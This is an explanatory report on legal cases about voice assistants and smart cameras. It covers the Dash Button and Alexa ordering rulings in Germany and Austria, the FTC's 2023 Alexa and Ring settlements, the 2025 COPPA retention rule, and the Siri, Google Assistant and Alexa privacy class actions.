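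Amazon's terms for the Dash Button allowed the price, the delivery cost and even the seller to change after set-up, and let Amazon send a substitute if the chosen product was unavailable. The appeal court held these clauses invalid because they were not transparent. Becker, a German lawyer, wrote in *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (2019) that the clauses turned each press into a lottery, in which a customer who wanted Ariel might receive Persil. The lottery comparison is apt for price, but the Ariel example is unfair to Amazon because the clause permitted only substitutes of the same brand, such as a slightly different pack size.

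Critics of the ruling answered that customers had chosen the button themselves and could cancel an order or return the goods, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *Ordering at the push of a button?* Becker did not think this was enough. A customer who wants to withdraw has to say so expressly, prove it if necessary, send the goods back in time and sometimes pay the postage. The right to withdraw therefore leaves the customer to undo an order that better information might have prevented. Becker's point applies equally to Alexa's free returns, which spare the customer only the postage.

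Amazon's terms also made the contracts subject to the law of Luxembourg, where it is based. The court applied German law anyway, because a company that sells to consumers in Germany cannot use a contract to remove the mandatory protections they have there. In October 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Amazon's attempt to appeal further.

### What the EU rule requires of a spoken order

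The Austrian consumer association VKI sued Amazon over Dash Button and Alexa voice orders, and Vienna's commercial court held both unlawful under the same EU rule in June 2020. VKI's *Bestellmodus bei Amazons „Alexa“ und „Dash-Button“ nicht gesetzeskonform* (2021) lists what was missing: the main characteristics of the goods, the total price, the customer's right to withdraw, and an express confirmation that the order would cost money. Amazon appealed but later withdrew the appeal, so the judgment became final. By then Amazon had taken the Dash Button off sale and improved Alexa's ordering process.

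The finding on confirmation is surprising because Amazon had told both Snopes and the ASA that customers had to confirm every purchase. Alexa may have worked differently in Austria, or a "yes" to a vague question may not be an express agreement to pay.

In a later case against the online shop Notino, Vienna's appeal court held that a button marked "order now" was not clear enough (VKI, 2025). In Britain, whose rule comes from the same directive, lawyers generally consider "buy now" sufficient, according to Osborne Clarke's *German court upholds decision that the Amazon Dash button breaches consumer law* (2019). Unlike "buy now", "order now" can also apply to things that are free.

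In January 2026, OLG München (2026) read the rule less strictly. It refused to apply the labelling requirement to a customer who had gone to an online shop to buy a car and pressed "Order", because the customer plainly knew that the car would cost money. By the same reasoning, someone who says "Alexa, buy dog food" may not need a reminder that dog food costs money. But the Alexa user still doesn't know the price, and the car ruling concerned the label, not the duty to state the price.

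A voice assistant can meet the rule more easily than a physical button because it can tell the customer the details of the order. Before taking an order for a familiar dog food, Alexa could name the brand and bag size, give the total price with delivery, and ask whether the customer wants to order it and pay. This would take a few seconds.

Ordering by voice works less well for expensive products such as washing machines. *Digitale Sprachassistenten* (2021), a study by Germany's consumer federation vzbv, points out that people can take in only a limited amount of information by ear, so they tend to depend on whatever the assistant recommends. Experts interviewed for the study thought buyers of expensive or risky products also needed something to look at, but worried less about cheap goods and repeat purchases. In the study's survey of 1,557 internet users, 88% said that being able to see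 or read product information was important when they ordered online.

VKI had less success when it objected to 13 clauses in Alexa's terms of use. In OGH (2021), Austria's Supreme Court let the dismissal of that claim stand without examining the clauses, because VKI had sued the Amazon company that sells the speakers, while customers accept the terms from a sister company that supplies the software. If a specialised consumer association can pick the wrong company within Amazon, a shopper whose agent buys from an unrelated shop may find it even harder to work out whom to hold responsible.

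Alexa+ again raises the problem of when the customer is informed. A customer can name a product and a maximum price, and when the price falls below that limit, Alexa+ orders the product automatically with the default card and address, according to Engadget's *Amazon is rolling out new shopping features for Alexa+*. The customer does not confirm the order when it is placed. Unlike a Dash Button owner, the customer has a limit on the price. But the Munich regional court held that information given at set-up did not count for later orders, and set-up may be the only time an Alexa+ customer gets any information before paying.

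Amazon could argue that the customer places the order when setting the price limit, not when Alexa+ carries out the order. At that point the customer would know the product and the highest possible price, but not the actual total. The Munich courts did not have to consider this argument, because a Dash Button did nothing until somebody pressed it. The FTC's orders against Apple and Google are more favorable to the argument, because they allow informed consent to future charges.

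## Recordings kept and opened to staff: the FTC's 2023 orders on Alexa and Ring

On 31 May 2023 the US Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued Amazon over how long it kept Alexa recordings of children's voices and how it handled parents' requests to delete them. The same day, the FTC sued Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, for letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos. Both companies had already agreed to settle. Amazon denied breaking the law in either case, the Associated Press reported.

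### What Amazon kept

Amazon launched its first Alexa products for children in May 2018. They included the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a speaker that cost about $70, and FreeTime on Alexa, a free service for controlling what a child could do with Alexa. To use them, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children had a profile by the time of the lawsuit. According to the FTC, Amazon linked the recordings and transcripts of the children's requests to these profiles.

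A year after the launch, several advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate. *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023), a statement by the privacy organisation EPIC, lists the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America among them. The groups had filmed a child telling the speaker to remember facts about her, including a walnut allergy. An adult then tried to delete everything, but when the child asked what Alexa remembered, it still mentioned the allergy, Courthouse News reported.

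The FTC later alleged a similar fault in how Amazon deleted recordings. Until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript in other databases, where it could still use the text to improve Alexa. Users had no way of knowing this, because selecting "delete recording" removed both the play button and the written text from the screen. The same happened when parents deleted their children's recordings. After the case, the FTC advised other businesses to remove such files from back-ups and separate databases too.

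In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it, Amazon introduced an option to delete recordings automatically. It left indefinite storage as the default, so it kept storing recordings from anyone who didn't find the setting.

The Alexa app asks for permission to use a phone's location, for example to give the local weather, and Amazon told users they could delete this data at any time. But deletion requests did not reach copies in secondary storage, which employees regularly used to improve Alexa. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018 and wrongly recorded it as fixed that October. It learned in April 2019 that the problem remained and took corrective action in September, then found further deletion errors on five occasions up to early 2022. When the government sued, Amazon still had not told users. Such failures over four years suggest that Amazon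 did not know where all its copies were, though a single failure could have been an ordinary software fault.

Between August 2018 and September 2019, Amazon also gave 30,000 employees access to the voice recordings, and about half had no business need for it. Many did not work on products that used Alexa. Amazon's policy was to let employees see only the sensitive data their jobs required. The FTC did not allege that any of the 30,000 had misused the recordings. It was unclear how many still had access in June 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023).

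### The four counts against Amazon

Two of the four counts alleged that Amazon deceived users by telling them they could delete their location data and voice recordings, then in many cases not deleting them. These counts were the simplest to prove, because the FTC only had to compare what Amazon promised with what it did. But a deception claim depends on the promise, so the FTC could not have called the practice deceptive if Amazon had clearly told users it would keep the transcripts.

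The third count alleged unfair privacy practices, and it covered four things:

1. Amazon kept children's voice recordings for longer than was reasonably necessary.
2. It stored location data where deletion requests did not reach it and employees could use it.
3. It did not make sure that deletion requests worked, or that failures did not happen again.
4. It did not tell people when it had failed to carry out their requests.

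The FTC had a good argument that users could not avoid the harm, since they had no way to check whether Amazon had deleted anything. Substantial injury was harder to show. The FTC pointed to the unauthorised use of people's data and the risk of further harm, such as unnecessary access by employees. Oddly, it treated that access only as part of the injury and did not list it among the unfair practices.

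The list also omits the indefinite storage of adults' recordings, which was Amazon's default. The FTC objected to that default only for children's recordings. For adults, it objected that Amazon kept data they had asked it to delete. Adults who sued Amazon privately over Alexa recordings relied on other laws.

The fourth count alleged that Amazon violated the COPPA Rule, the FTC's regulation on children's data, by keeping children's recordings too long, failing to delete the transcripts when parents asked, and giving parents incomplete and untruthful notice of their right to deletion. A violation of the rule automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the FTC did not need to prove substantial injury. The fourth count was also the only one for which the government sought a civil penalty.

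### Whether better speech recognition justifies keeping recordings

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings indefinitely: to respond to the children's requests, to let parents review the recordings, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC had simple answers to the first two. Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. Some parents may want to review recordings, but that does not require Amazon to keep every one forever.

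The third reason, training Alexa to understand children, matters most to AI developers. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for this training. Better recognition helps the children who use Alexa as well as Amazon. The FTC said in one sentence, without explaining why, that Amazon did not need to keep the recordings indefinitely to continue improving the system.

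COPPA's limit on retention would have no effect if companies could keep recordings just because they might be useful for training. Amazon could have made that argument, since a developer may want old recordings again each time it trains a new model. But by the same reasoning, a company would never have to delete a recording.

Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", as EPIC reported, which he meant as a warning to other companies collecting data for AI. Neither claimed that training a model on children's voices is unlawful in itself.

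Amazon responded that it obtained verified consent from parents, let them choose whether to save recordings, and discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before it launched the children's service. It did not claim that the FTC had approved indefinite storage in those discussions, though such approval would have strengthened its defence. By May 2019 the FTC had published guidance that companies could not store children's voice recordings indefinitely, according to The Intercept (2019). Parental consent does not fully answer the charge either, because COPPA limits how long a company may keep a child's data even when a parent has agreed to its collection.

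### What Amazon agreed to

Judge Tana Lin signed the settlement on 19 July 2023. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon must:

- pay a civil penalty of $25 million;
- identify child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child returns;
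- delete all voice recordings, transcripts and location data covered by a user's or parent's request;
- stop using data after its deletion to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes AI models;
- post a notice about the settlement for six months in the Alexa FAQs and on the home page of its Parent Dashboard;
- publish its reasons for keeping voice and location data and explain how to have the data deleted;
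- not mislead users about how it stores, deletes or gives access to this data;
- run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years.

The $25 million penalty went to the US Treasury, so the families received none of it. It came to about $31 for each child profile. Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, according to the complaint, or roughly $25 million every 35 minutes.

The order restricted indefinite storage less than the complaint might suggest. Amazon must delete recordings from abandoned profiles, but it can keep those of a child who still uses Alexa for as long as the parent's settings allow. A child who talks to the speaker every week from age four could have eight years of recordings stored by age twelve. The COPPA Rule still applied to those recordings, but the order set no date for deleting them.

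The order also did surprisingly little about the 30,000 employees' access to voice recordings. The 20-year programme requires Amazon to restrict employees' access to location data, review that access every year and train the people who handle the data. For voice recordings, Amazon only has to be truthful about who can hear them.

The FTC announced that the settlement would prohibit Amazon from using the deleted data to train its algorithms. This applies to future training, but the order expressly allows Amazon to keep using any product it created before it processed a deletion. If Amazon trained Alexa in 2018 on a transcript that a parent thought had been deleted, it had to delete only the transcript and could keep the improved system.

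Amazon cannot escape the order by renaming its voice assistant, because the order covers any comparable successor to Alexa. That presumably includes Alexa+.

### Who could watch Ring's videos

Ring's case deals more directly with people inside a company looking at customers' recordings, although Ring makes cameras rather than voice assistants. It had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016. Customers used them as baby monitors and put them in bedrooms and bathrooms.

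Before September 2017, Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to every customer's videos, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023). An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could open footage from inside customers' bedrooms. Ring stored the videos without encryption, and until July 2017 it did nothing to stop staff from downloading and sharing them.

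Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of videos belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported this, her supervisor told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed on the report only after noticing that all the videos the man watched were of "pretty girls". Ring then fired the employee.

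Ring tightened access in several steps over the next year and a half, but misuse continued. In January 2018 another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her videos. That May, an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings without her consent. From February 2019 most staff could open a private video only with the customer's consent. Before then, Ring had no effective way to detect misuse and learned of these incidents because people reported them, so nobody knows how many others there were. Amazon bought Ring in February 2018, after some of the worst failures but before Ring had corrected all of them.

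Some staff watched videos for legitimate reasons, either to label people and objects to train Ring's algorithms or to help customers with problems. The FTC objected that Ring had not properly asked customers for consent. Before December 2017, Ring's terms said it could use recordings to improve and develop products, but did not explain that employees and contractors would watch them. Ring then added a description of this to its long privacy policy and asked customers to tick a box accepting the policy and the terms of service, which the FTC did not regard as real consent.

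### Ring's weak security

Ring also failed to protect customers' accounts against two common kinds of attack. In credential stuffing, attackers try usernames and passwords stolen from another service. In a brute force attack, they use software to guess passwords repeatedly. Ring accepted passwords as simple as "abcd1234". In April 2019, a security researcher warned Ring that he had guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without the company noticing. The next month Ring began to offer two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. It did little to encourage customers to use it, and fewer than 2% turned it on in 2019.

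Between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers broke into the accounts of about 55,000 Ring customers in the United States. In at least 910 of those accounts, they took further actions, such as watching live or stored video. Some spoke through the cameras, directing racist slurs at children and threatening an 87-year-old woman. One child became so afraid of her bedroom that she needed therapy.

The FTC brought three counts against Ring, alleging that the company's security claims were deceptive and that both the staff access and the poor account security were unfair. It described the injury more concretely than in the Alexa case. It said customers had lost money because they paid for a reasonably private and secure camera and received something worse. They had also spent time filing police reports and shopping for safer devices. The FTC could have made a similar argument about people who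 bought an Echo because of Amazon's privacy promises, but it did not.

### What Ring agreed to

Ring had to pay $5.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds. In April 2024, the FTC sent 117,044 PayPal payments worth more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each, but some people did not accept the money. After a second round in August 2025, refunds had reached more than $5.4 million, and the agency then tried the payment service Zelle for people who had not yet taken theirs, according to the FTC's *Ring Refunds*. The Alexa families got no refunds because the government sued Amazon for civil penalties under COPPA, whereas it sued Ring only under Section 5.

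The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) allows Ring's employees and contractors to view private recordings only when the law requires it, when the customer has agreed, or to investigate suspected illegal activity, protect Ring's legal rights, or prevent harm or financial loss. Reviewers must be trained and must confirm that they will watch a recording only for the stated purpose. Ring must also log each time someone opens a recording, which would have exposed the employee who watched thousands of videos in 2017.

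The Ring order defines consent similarly to the 2014 app store settlements, so ticking a box to accept general terms is not enough. Agreement also doesn't count if Ring obtains it through a screen designed to manipulate the customer's choice.

Ring must follow these rules for 20 years, with an outside assessment after the first year and every two years after that. It must also encrypt its recordings and offer two-factor authentication or something equally secure. These requirements would have suited Alexa's voice recordings equally well, but the FTC did not obtain them in the Alexa case.

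### Deleting the models as well as the data

Ring also had to delete some of its algorithms. This remedy, known as algorithm deletion, requires a company to destroy data it obtained or kept unlawfully and the models or other products it built from that data. In its advice to businesses on the two cases, the FTC cited its earlier algorithm deletion orders against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, the photo app Everalbum and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children.

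The order gave Ring 30 days to delete recordings that it had collected before March 2018 and that employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development. The cut-off fits the history of the case, since in February 2018 Ring started limiting such research to videos that people had made public or agreed in writing to share. Ring had 90 days to delete the numerical representations of people's faces it had collected before March 2018, along with any model or algorithm it had developed even partly from the annotated recordings. In its announcement, the FTC said more loosely that Ring would have to delete any customer videos from before 2018.

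The duty to delete models had two limits. It applied only to models that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as derived from those recordings. A company with poor records of its training data might therefore have less to delete than a careful one. Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible, but its chief executive had to name the model and explain the problem to the FTC in a sworn statement.

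The FTC warned businesses that if they misused consumer data, they might well lose the products they built with it. Ring had to delete models it had built from customers' recordings, but Amazon kept every model it had trained. The FTC may have treated them differently because deleting Amazon's models would have been more disruptive. Ring's recordings formed a defined group and were more than five years old by June 2023, so Ring had probably replaced many of the models it built from them. Amazon had mixed the transcripts it should have deleted with a huge number of other recordings, and an order to destroy everything it had trained on them might have disabled Alexa's speech recognition for all users.

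This weakens the remedy as a deterrent, because a company is most likely to keep a model when the model is important to its business and the company can no longer separate the unlawful data from the rest. Those are also the cases in which the company has gained the most from using that data.

### The COPPA retention rule since 2025

The Alexa order binds only Amazon, but the COPPA Rule also covers its competitors, and the FTC has since made the rule's limits on storage more explicit.

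The old rule's standard of reasonable necessity set no time limit. When the FTC reviewed the rule in 2019, with voice-enabled devices as one of the topics, some commenters worried that companies could read the wording as permission to keep data indefinitely. The agency replied in 2024 that the rule already prohibited this, but proposed clearer wording. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025).

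The current text, in eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, explicitly bars companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. A company must also have a written policy that gives its purposes for collecting the information, its business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. The policy must appear in the company's online privacy notice. A default setting that stores a child's recordings until a parent deletes them would be very hard to defend under this rule, because it sets no timeframe for deletion.

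Companies can still use children's recordings to improve their products. The FTC's draft would have barred them from keeping data for a "secondary purpose", and the IAB, an advertising trade group, asked whether that included product improvement. The FTC answered that a company may have several purposes, including improving its service, as long as it discloses each one along with a business need and a timeframe. It then removed the phrase. Training a speech recognition system can be a valid reason to keep recordings of a child's voice for a limited time. This is more permissive than Levine's remark about algorithms might suggest.

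EPIC had asked for a stricter rule that would let companies keep data only as long as was necessary and proportionate "to provide the service requested by a child or parent". This would have made it difficult to store recordings for training, because improving speech recognition is not part of the service a child requests when asking Alexa for a joke. The FTC declined, partly because another part of COPPA already bars companies from collecting more data than a child's activity requires.

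The amendments also changed the rules on parental consent and added a consent requirement for AI training, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). But the ban on indefinite storage applies even to data that a parent has agreed to share.

Several commenters asked for exceptions. Epic Games wanted online games to be allowed to keep children's scores and purchases indefinitely, and others wanted parents to be able to tell a company to keep their child's data. The FTC made no exceptions, though it said a company could keep data for a set period after a child last used the service. This is in tension with the Alexa order, which lets a parent stop Amazon from deleting an inactive profile. When the government announced that order, Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, said some parents might want to save the recordings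 for sentimental reasons and that the choice should be theirs. Under the amended rule, Amazon would apparently still need to set a date for deleting them.

The rule sets no maximum retention period, so each company chooses its own and explains it. If a company kept children's recordings for ten years to improve its speech recognition, the FTC would have to argue that this was longer than reasonably necessary. The Alexa settlement does little to support that argument, because the complaint challenged only indefinite storage and the 18-month limit applies only to unused profiles.

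The retention rule also covers only personal information and does not mention models trained on that information. A company that deletes a child's recordings on time can apparently keep a model it trained on them, and the FTC would need an order like Ring's to make the company destroy the model.

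## Accidental recordings and undisclosed human reviewers: Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to Alexa recordings. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT published a similar story about Google Assistant, based on more than 1,000 recordings it had obtained from a contractor. Later that month a contractor told The Guardian that the people who graded Siri's answers regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

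The companies confirmed that people listened to recordings, but said they heard only a small sample. Google put the share at about 0.2% of recordings, and Apple said it graded less than 1% of each day's Siri activations. Customers could have read that the companies used recordings to improve their products, but they were much less likely to have learned that this involved people listening to them. The FTC later objected to undisclosed human review at Ring as well.

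### Why reviewers hear the mistakes

Most requests to voice assistants are mundane, such as setting a timer or playing a song. The embarrassing recordings came largely from accidental activations. Part of a reviewer's job is to find these, because the automatic second check on a company's servers misses some. A reviewer can tell at once that nobody said "Hey Siri" and label the recording as a mistake, and engineers can use the labelled recordings to train a better detector.

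A company that wants fewer accidental recordings therefore has a good reason to let staff listen to the ones it already has. But this also means that reviewers are likely to hear an unusually large share of the conversations nobody meant to record. VRT counted 153 recordings in which nobody had given the command, or about 15% of what it heard. (The contractor's recordings were not a random sample, so the true share among Google's reviewers could have been higher or lower.)

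### How often assistants wake by mistake

*When Speakers Are All Ears*, a 2020 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London, measured accidental activations. The researchers played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to popular smart speakers, twice, in both the United States and Britain. In some cases, the speakers activated accidentally 0.95 times per hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words spoken. On some devices, a tenth of these activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a few sentences. The companies have since changed both their devices and their detection software, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

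Newer figures come from Amazon's own records, which emerged in a lawsuit over Alexa. In the *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026), Judge Robert Lasnik cited evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month. An Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wakes by mistake in about one in a million of those checks, or about 2.4 times a month.

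At the rate in the 2020 study, about two and a half hours of television would produce as many. The difference is understandable, because the researchers played speech without a break, while Amazon's average includes nights and empty rooms. The detectors may also have improved since the study.

Lasnik also put false wakes at about 1% of recordings, which would fit a household that talks to Alexa three to ten times a day. Even at that rate, there were hundreds of millions of false wakes. Amazon called them "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to describe them publicly as "very rare" because most customers would eventually experience one.

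### Europe's regulators and the move to opt-in review

On 1 August 2019, within weeks of VRT's story, the Hamburg data protection authority announced a proceeding to bar Google's staff and contractors from evaluating recordings for three months. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally takes the lead, and Google's is in Ireland. Hamburg relied on an exception that lets another authority take urgent measures in its own territory for up to three months. It got the pause without having to win a dispute, because Google said it had already stopped transcribing recordings across the EU and would not resume for at least three months.

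Apple suspended its grading programme worldwide the next day. At the end of August it apologised and said it would no longer keep Siri recordings by default, and that only its own employees would listen to recordings, and only those from people who had opted in. In September Google also said it would ask users, including existing ones, to opt in before anyone listened to their recordings.

Amazon made a smaller change. In August 2019 it added a setting that let Alexa users opt out of human review, so recordings from users who had never heard of the reviewers could still be reviewed.

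In February 2025, the French League of Human Rights filed a complaint about Siri recordings after hearing from Thomas Le Bonniec, who had listened to them in 2019 for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed in October 2025 that it had opened a criminal inquiry and assigned it to the police's cybercrime office. An inquiry of this kind comes before any decision on charges. Apple had said in January 2025 that it had never sold Siri data to anyone or used it to build marketing profiles.

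In the United States, the FTC's 2023 order on Alexa dealt with storage and deletion, while private plaintiffs sued over accidental recording in three long class actions against Apple, Google and Amazon.

### Lopez v. Apple

Owners of Apple devices sued the company in August 2019, within weeks of The Guardian's report. According to AARP, they alleged that Siri recorded private conversations without their consent and that Apple shared the recordings with outside firms, which transcribed them to improve Apple's dictation. They also alleged that the recordings helped advertisers target them.

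In September 2021, Judge Jeffrey White let most of the case proceed, Reuters reported. The plaintiffs could pursue claims under the federal Wiretap Act and California privacy law, and a claim against Apple for breach of contract. White dismissed the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. The plaintiffs had trouble showing such a loss from Siri's mistakes because they had bought their phones for many other reasons.

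Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle the case before trial, and admitted no wrongdoing. According to Courthouse News, the class covers people in the United States who owned or bought a Siri device and whose private communications Apple obtained or shared through an unintended activation between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024. Judge White gave the settlement final approval on 16 October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, an announcement by Lowey, one of the law firms that represented the class.

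Most people can't prove that they meet this definition. They may remember Siri interrupting a conversation, but will rarely know what it recorded or who heard it. Claimants therefore only had to state that a device had activated by accident during a private conversation. White could accept that in a settlement because Apple had agreed to pay, whereas at a trial Apple could have challenged each claimant's memory.

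### In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation

The Google case began in July 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that devices with Google Assistant recorded and sent audio when nobody had said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that some of it went to outside contractors. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports a further allegation that devices could switch on to collect training data for speech recognition, or in response to "alarm events" such as breaking glass. Users also objected to advertisements they believed were based on these recordings, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

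The plaintiffs amended their complaint four times, and Google tried three times to have it dismissed. In January 2022 Google got a fraud claim and a claim under a California consumer protection law dismissed, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*, a timeline of the case. Eight claims survived, including breach of contract and claims under the Unfair Competition Law, the federal Wiretap Act, the Stored Communications Act (a federal law on disclosing stored messages) and the California statute that requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

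A claim can survive for each plaintiff individually and still be unsuitable for a class action. To certify a class, a judge must find, among other things, that the members' claims are similar enough to decide together and that the named plaintiffs are suitable representatives. The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to certify three classes:

- people who had bought a Google device;
- users with recordings from false accepts;
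- users whose recordings Google had shared with a human reviewer.

In December 2023, Freeman certified a class only for the buyers' claims of breach of contract and violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Law360 reported that the plaintiffs had offered a suitable representative for the buyers but not for the two privacy groups. The people with the most direct complaint, that Google had recorded them or let someone listen, therefore had no certified class.

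Google also tried to move much of the case to arbitration, a private procedure in which customers usually have to bring their claims one at a time. It argued that many customers had agreed to this when they bought or set up a device. Freeman refused in January 2024 because Google had litigated for four years before asking. The following year, more than 69,000 customers opted out of the class to bring individual arbitrations. Google, now opposing arbitration, asked the judge to block them, and she refused that request too. A company pays fees for each arbitration, so tens of thousands at once can cost it more than a class action.

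In February 2025 Google asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the buyers could not prove most elements of their claims. The parties settled for $68 million before Freeman ruled on the request and before a trial planned for September 2025. Google denied wrongdoing.

The settlement again included the privacy group, as a second class alongside the buyers. This class includes members of users' households, who may never have agreed to any of Google's terms (Levine, 2026, *$68M Google Device Privacy Class Action Settlement*). Freeman held the final hearing on 1 October 2026 and approved the settlement on 13 October, overruling seven objections. When Rijo reported on the approval on 19 October, the court still had to enter a judgment before anyone could be paid.

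### What a claimant receives

The table shows how much of each settlement is left for claimants. The fee listed for Apple is the amount the plaintiffs' lawyers requested. *Apple Users' Attys Near OK On $28.5M Fees For Privacy Deal* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Judge White called that amount "legally appropriate" in August 2025.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $95 million | $68 million |
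| Lawyers' fees | $28.5 million (30%, requested) | about $22.7 million (one third) |
| Lawyers' costs | not included here | $1 million |
| Awards to lead plaintiffs | not included here | $20,000 (four people) |
| Left for claimants, before the cost of running the settlement | at most $66.5 million | about $44.3 million |
| Payment | up to $20 per device, for up to five devices | about $18 to $56 for buyers, $2 to $10 for the privacy class |

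About 1.49 million people filed claims against Google, so the average payment is at most $44.3 million ÷ 1.49 million, or nearly $30. It is that high only because so few people filed. Law360 reported in May 2025 that the certified class had 30 million members, and if all of them had filed, each would have received about $1.48.

Apple's settlement would pay the full $20 per device only if people claimed for no more than about 3.3 million devices ($66.5 million ÷ $20). If they claimed for 10 million, the payment would fall to $6.65 per device. Fortune (2025), citing estimates in court documents, reported that the parties expected only 3% to 5% of eligible consumers to file claims.

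In most cases, people in the class of Google speaker buyers receive at least several times as much as people in the privacy class, whose conversations the speakers recorded. The court had certified only the buyers' class, so only the buyers had a realistic chance of a verdict. California's wiretap law allows $5,000 for each violation, at least 500 times what a member of the privacy class will get. But few members of that class could have proved a violation, and settlement amounts reflect the chance of winning.

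The sums are small for the companies. They exceed the $25 million penalty in the FTC's Alexa case, but they cover about a decade of recordings.

### Garner v. Amazon: customers who accepted the terms

The Alexa suit, filed in Seattle in June 2021, is the most informative of the three because Amazon did not settle and Judge Lasnik had to decide more of the legal questions. He divided the plaintiffs into registered users, who had set up an Alexa device themselves, and unregistered users, who lived in a home where someone else had set it up.

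Washington's wiretap law requires the consent of everyone in a private conversation, and the state's Supreme Court has described it as among the most restrictive in the country. The law didn't help the registered users, who had seen a set-up screen headed "Welcome to Alexa!". The screen stated that Amazon "processes and retains audio, interactions, and other data in the cloud", and that tapping "Continue" meant accepting Amazon's terms. The plaintiffs objected that Amazon had not asked for consent to each recording and had never said it would record private conversations without a wake word.

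But the plaintiffs' own complaint quoted Amazon's warning that Alexa would sometimes record by accident, which Amazon compared to a person in the street turning around after hearing what sounds like their name. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2022), Lasnik concluded that this process amounted to consent. That ended the registered users' wiretap claims under state and federal law, as Law Street Media's *Consumers Score Partial Victory Against Amazon in 'Alexa' Voice Recording Privacy Suit* reported. He also dismissed a Stored Communications Act claim because the plaintiffs' lawyers had not answered one of Amazon's arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022).

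The registered users still had a claim under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. On 7 July 2025 Lasnik certified them as a nationwide class. ConsumerAffairs reported that he considered a class action the only practical way to hear their claims because millions of people said the same conduct had injured them. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision, objecting that the class included every registered user who might have been recorded, even those who had suffered no injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025).

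Nine months after certifying the class, Lasnik dismissed its claim. A private plaintiff under the Washington statute has to prove five things: an unfair or deceptive act, in trade or commerce, that affects the public interest, injures the plaintiff's business or property, and caused that injury. The plaintiffs accused Amazon of hiding four things from its customers, and Lasnik took them in turn:

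1. **False wakes, and the moment of sound before the wake word.** Amazon had disclosed both. Its FAQs had mentioned the audio from before the wake word since 2014. Nor did Amazon have to publish how often false wakes occurred, since it had told customers nothing that the missing number made misleading.
2. **Keeping and reviewing recordings from false wakes.** Amazon had disclosed this clearly since at least 2019. Lasnik assumed for the sake of argument that its earlier disclosures were misleading.
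3. **Indefinite storage and failed deletions.** Amazon had disclosed that it kept recordings and used them to improve its "services", a word Lasnik read as covering anything Amazon offers. He assumed that its promise to delete recordings was misleading, because it kept the transcripts.
4. **Weak security.** The plaintiffs could not point to any statement by Amazon that was false.

That left two possible deceptions, and the plaintiffs could not connect either to a loss. According to undisputed evidence, nobody had reviewed the false wakes from their accounts, and none of them claimed to have tried to delete a recording. They argued instead that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. Lasnik was willing to treat that as an injury, but he reasoned that the allegedly misleading disclosures could not have caused it, because none of the plaintiffs had shown that they had read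 them.

Amazon therefore benefited twice from customers not reading its terms. A customer who taps "Continue" without reading the terms consents to the recording, and also cannot complain that the terms were misleading. Each rule makes sense on its own, because people could otherwise escape contracts by not reading them, and clearer terms would make no difference to a customer who never read them. Together, the rules leave this kind of private claim only to the few customers who can prove they read the terms.

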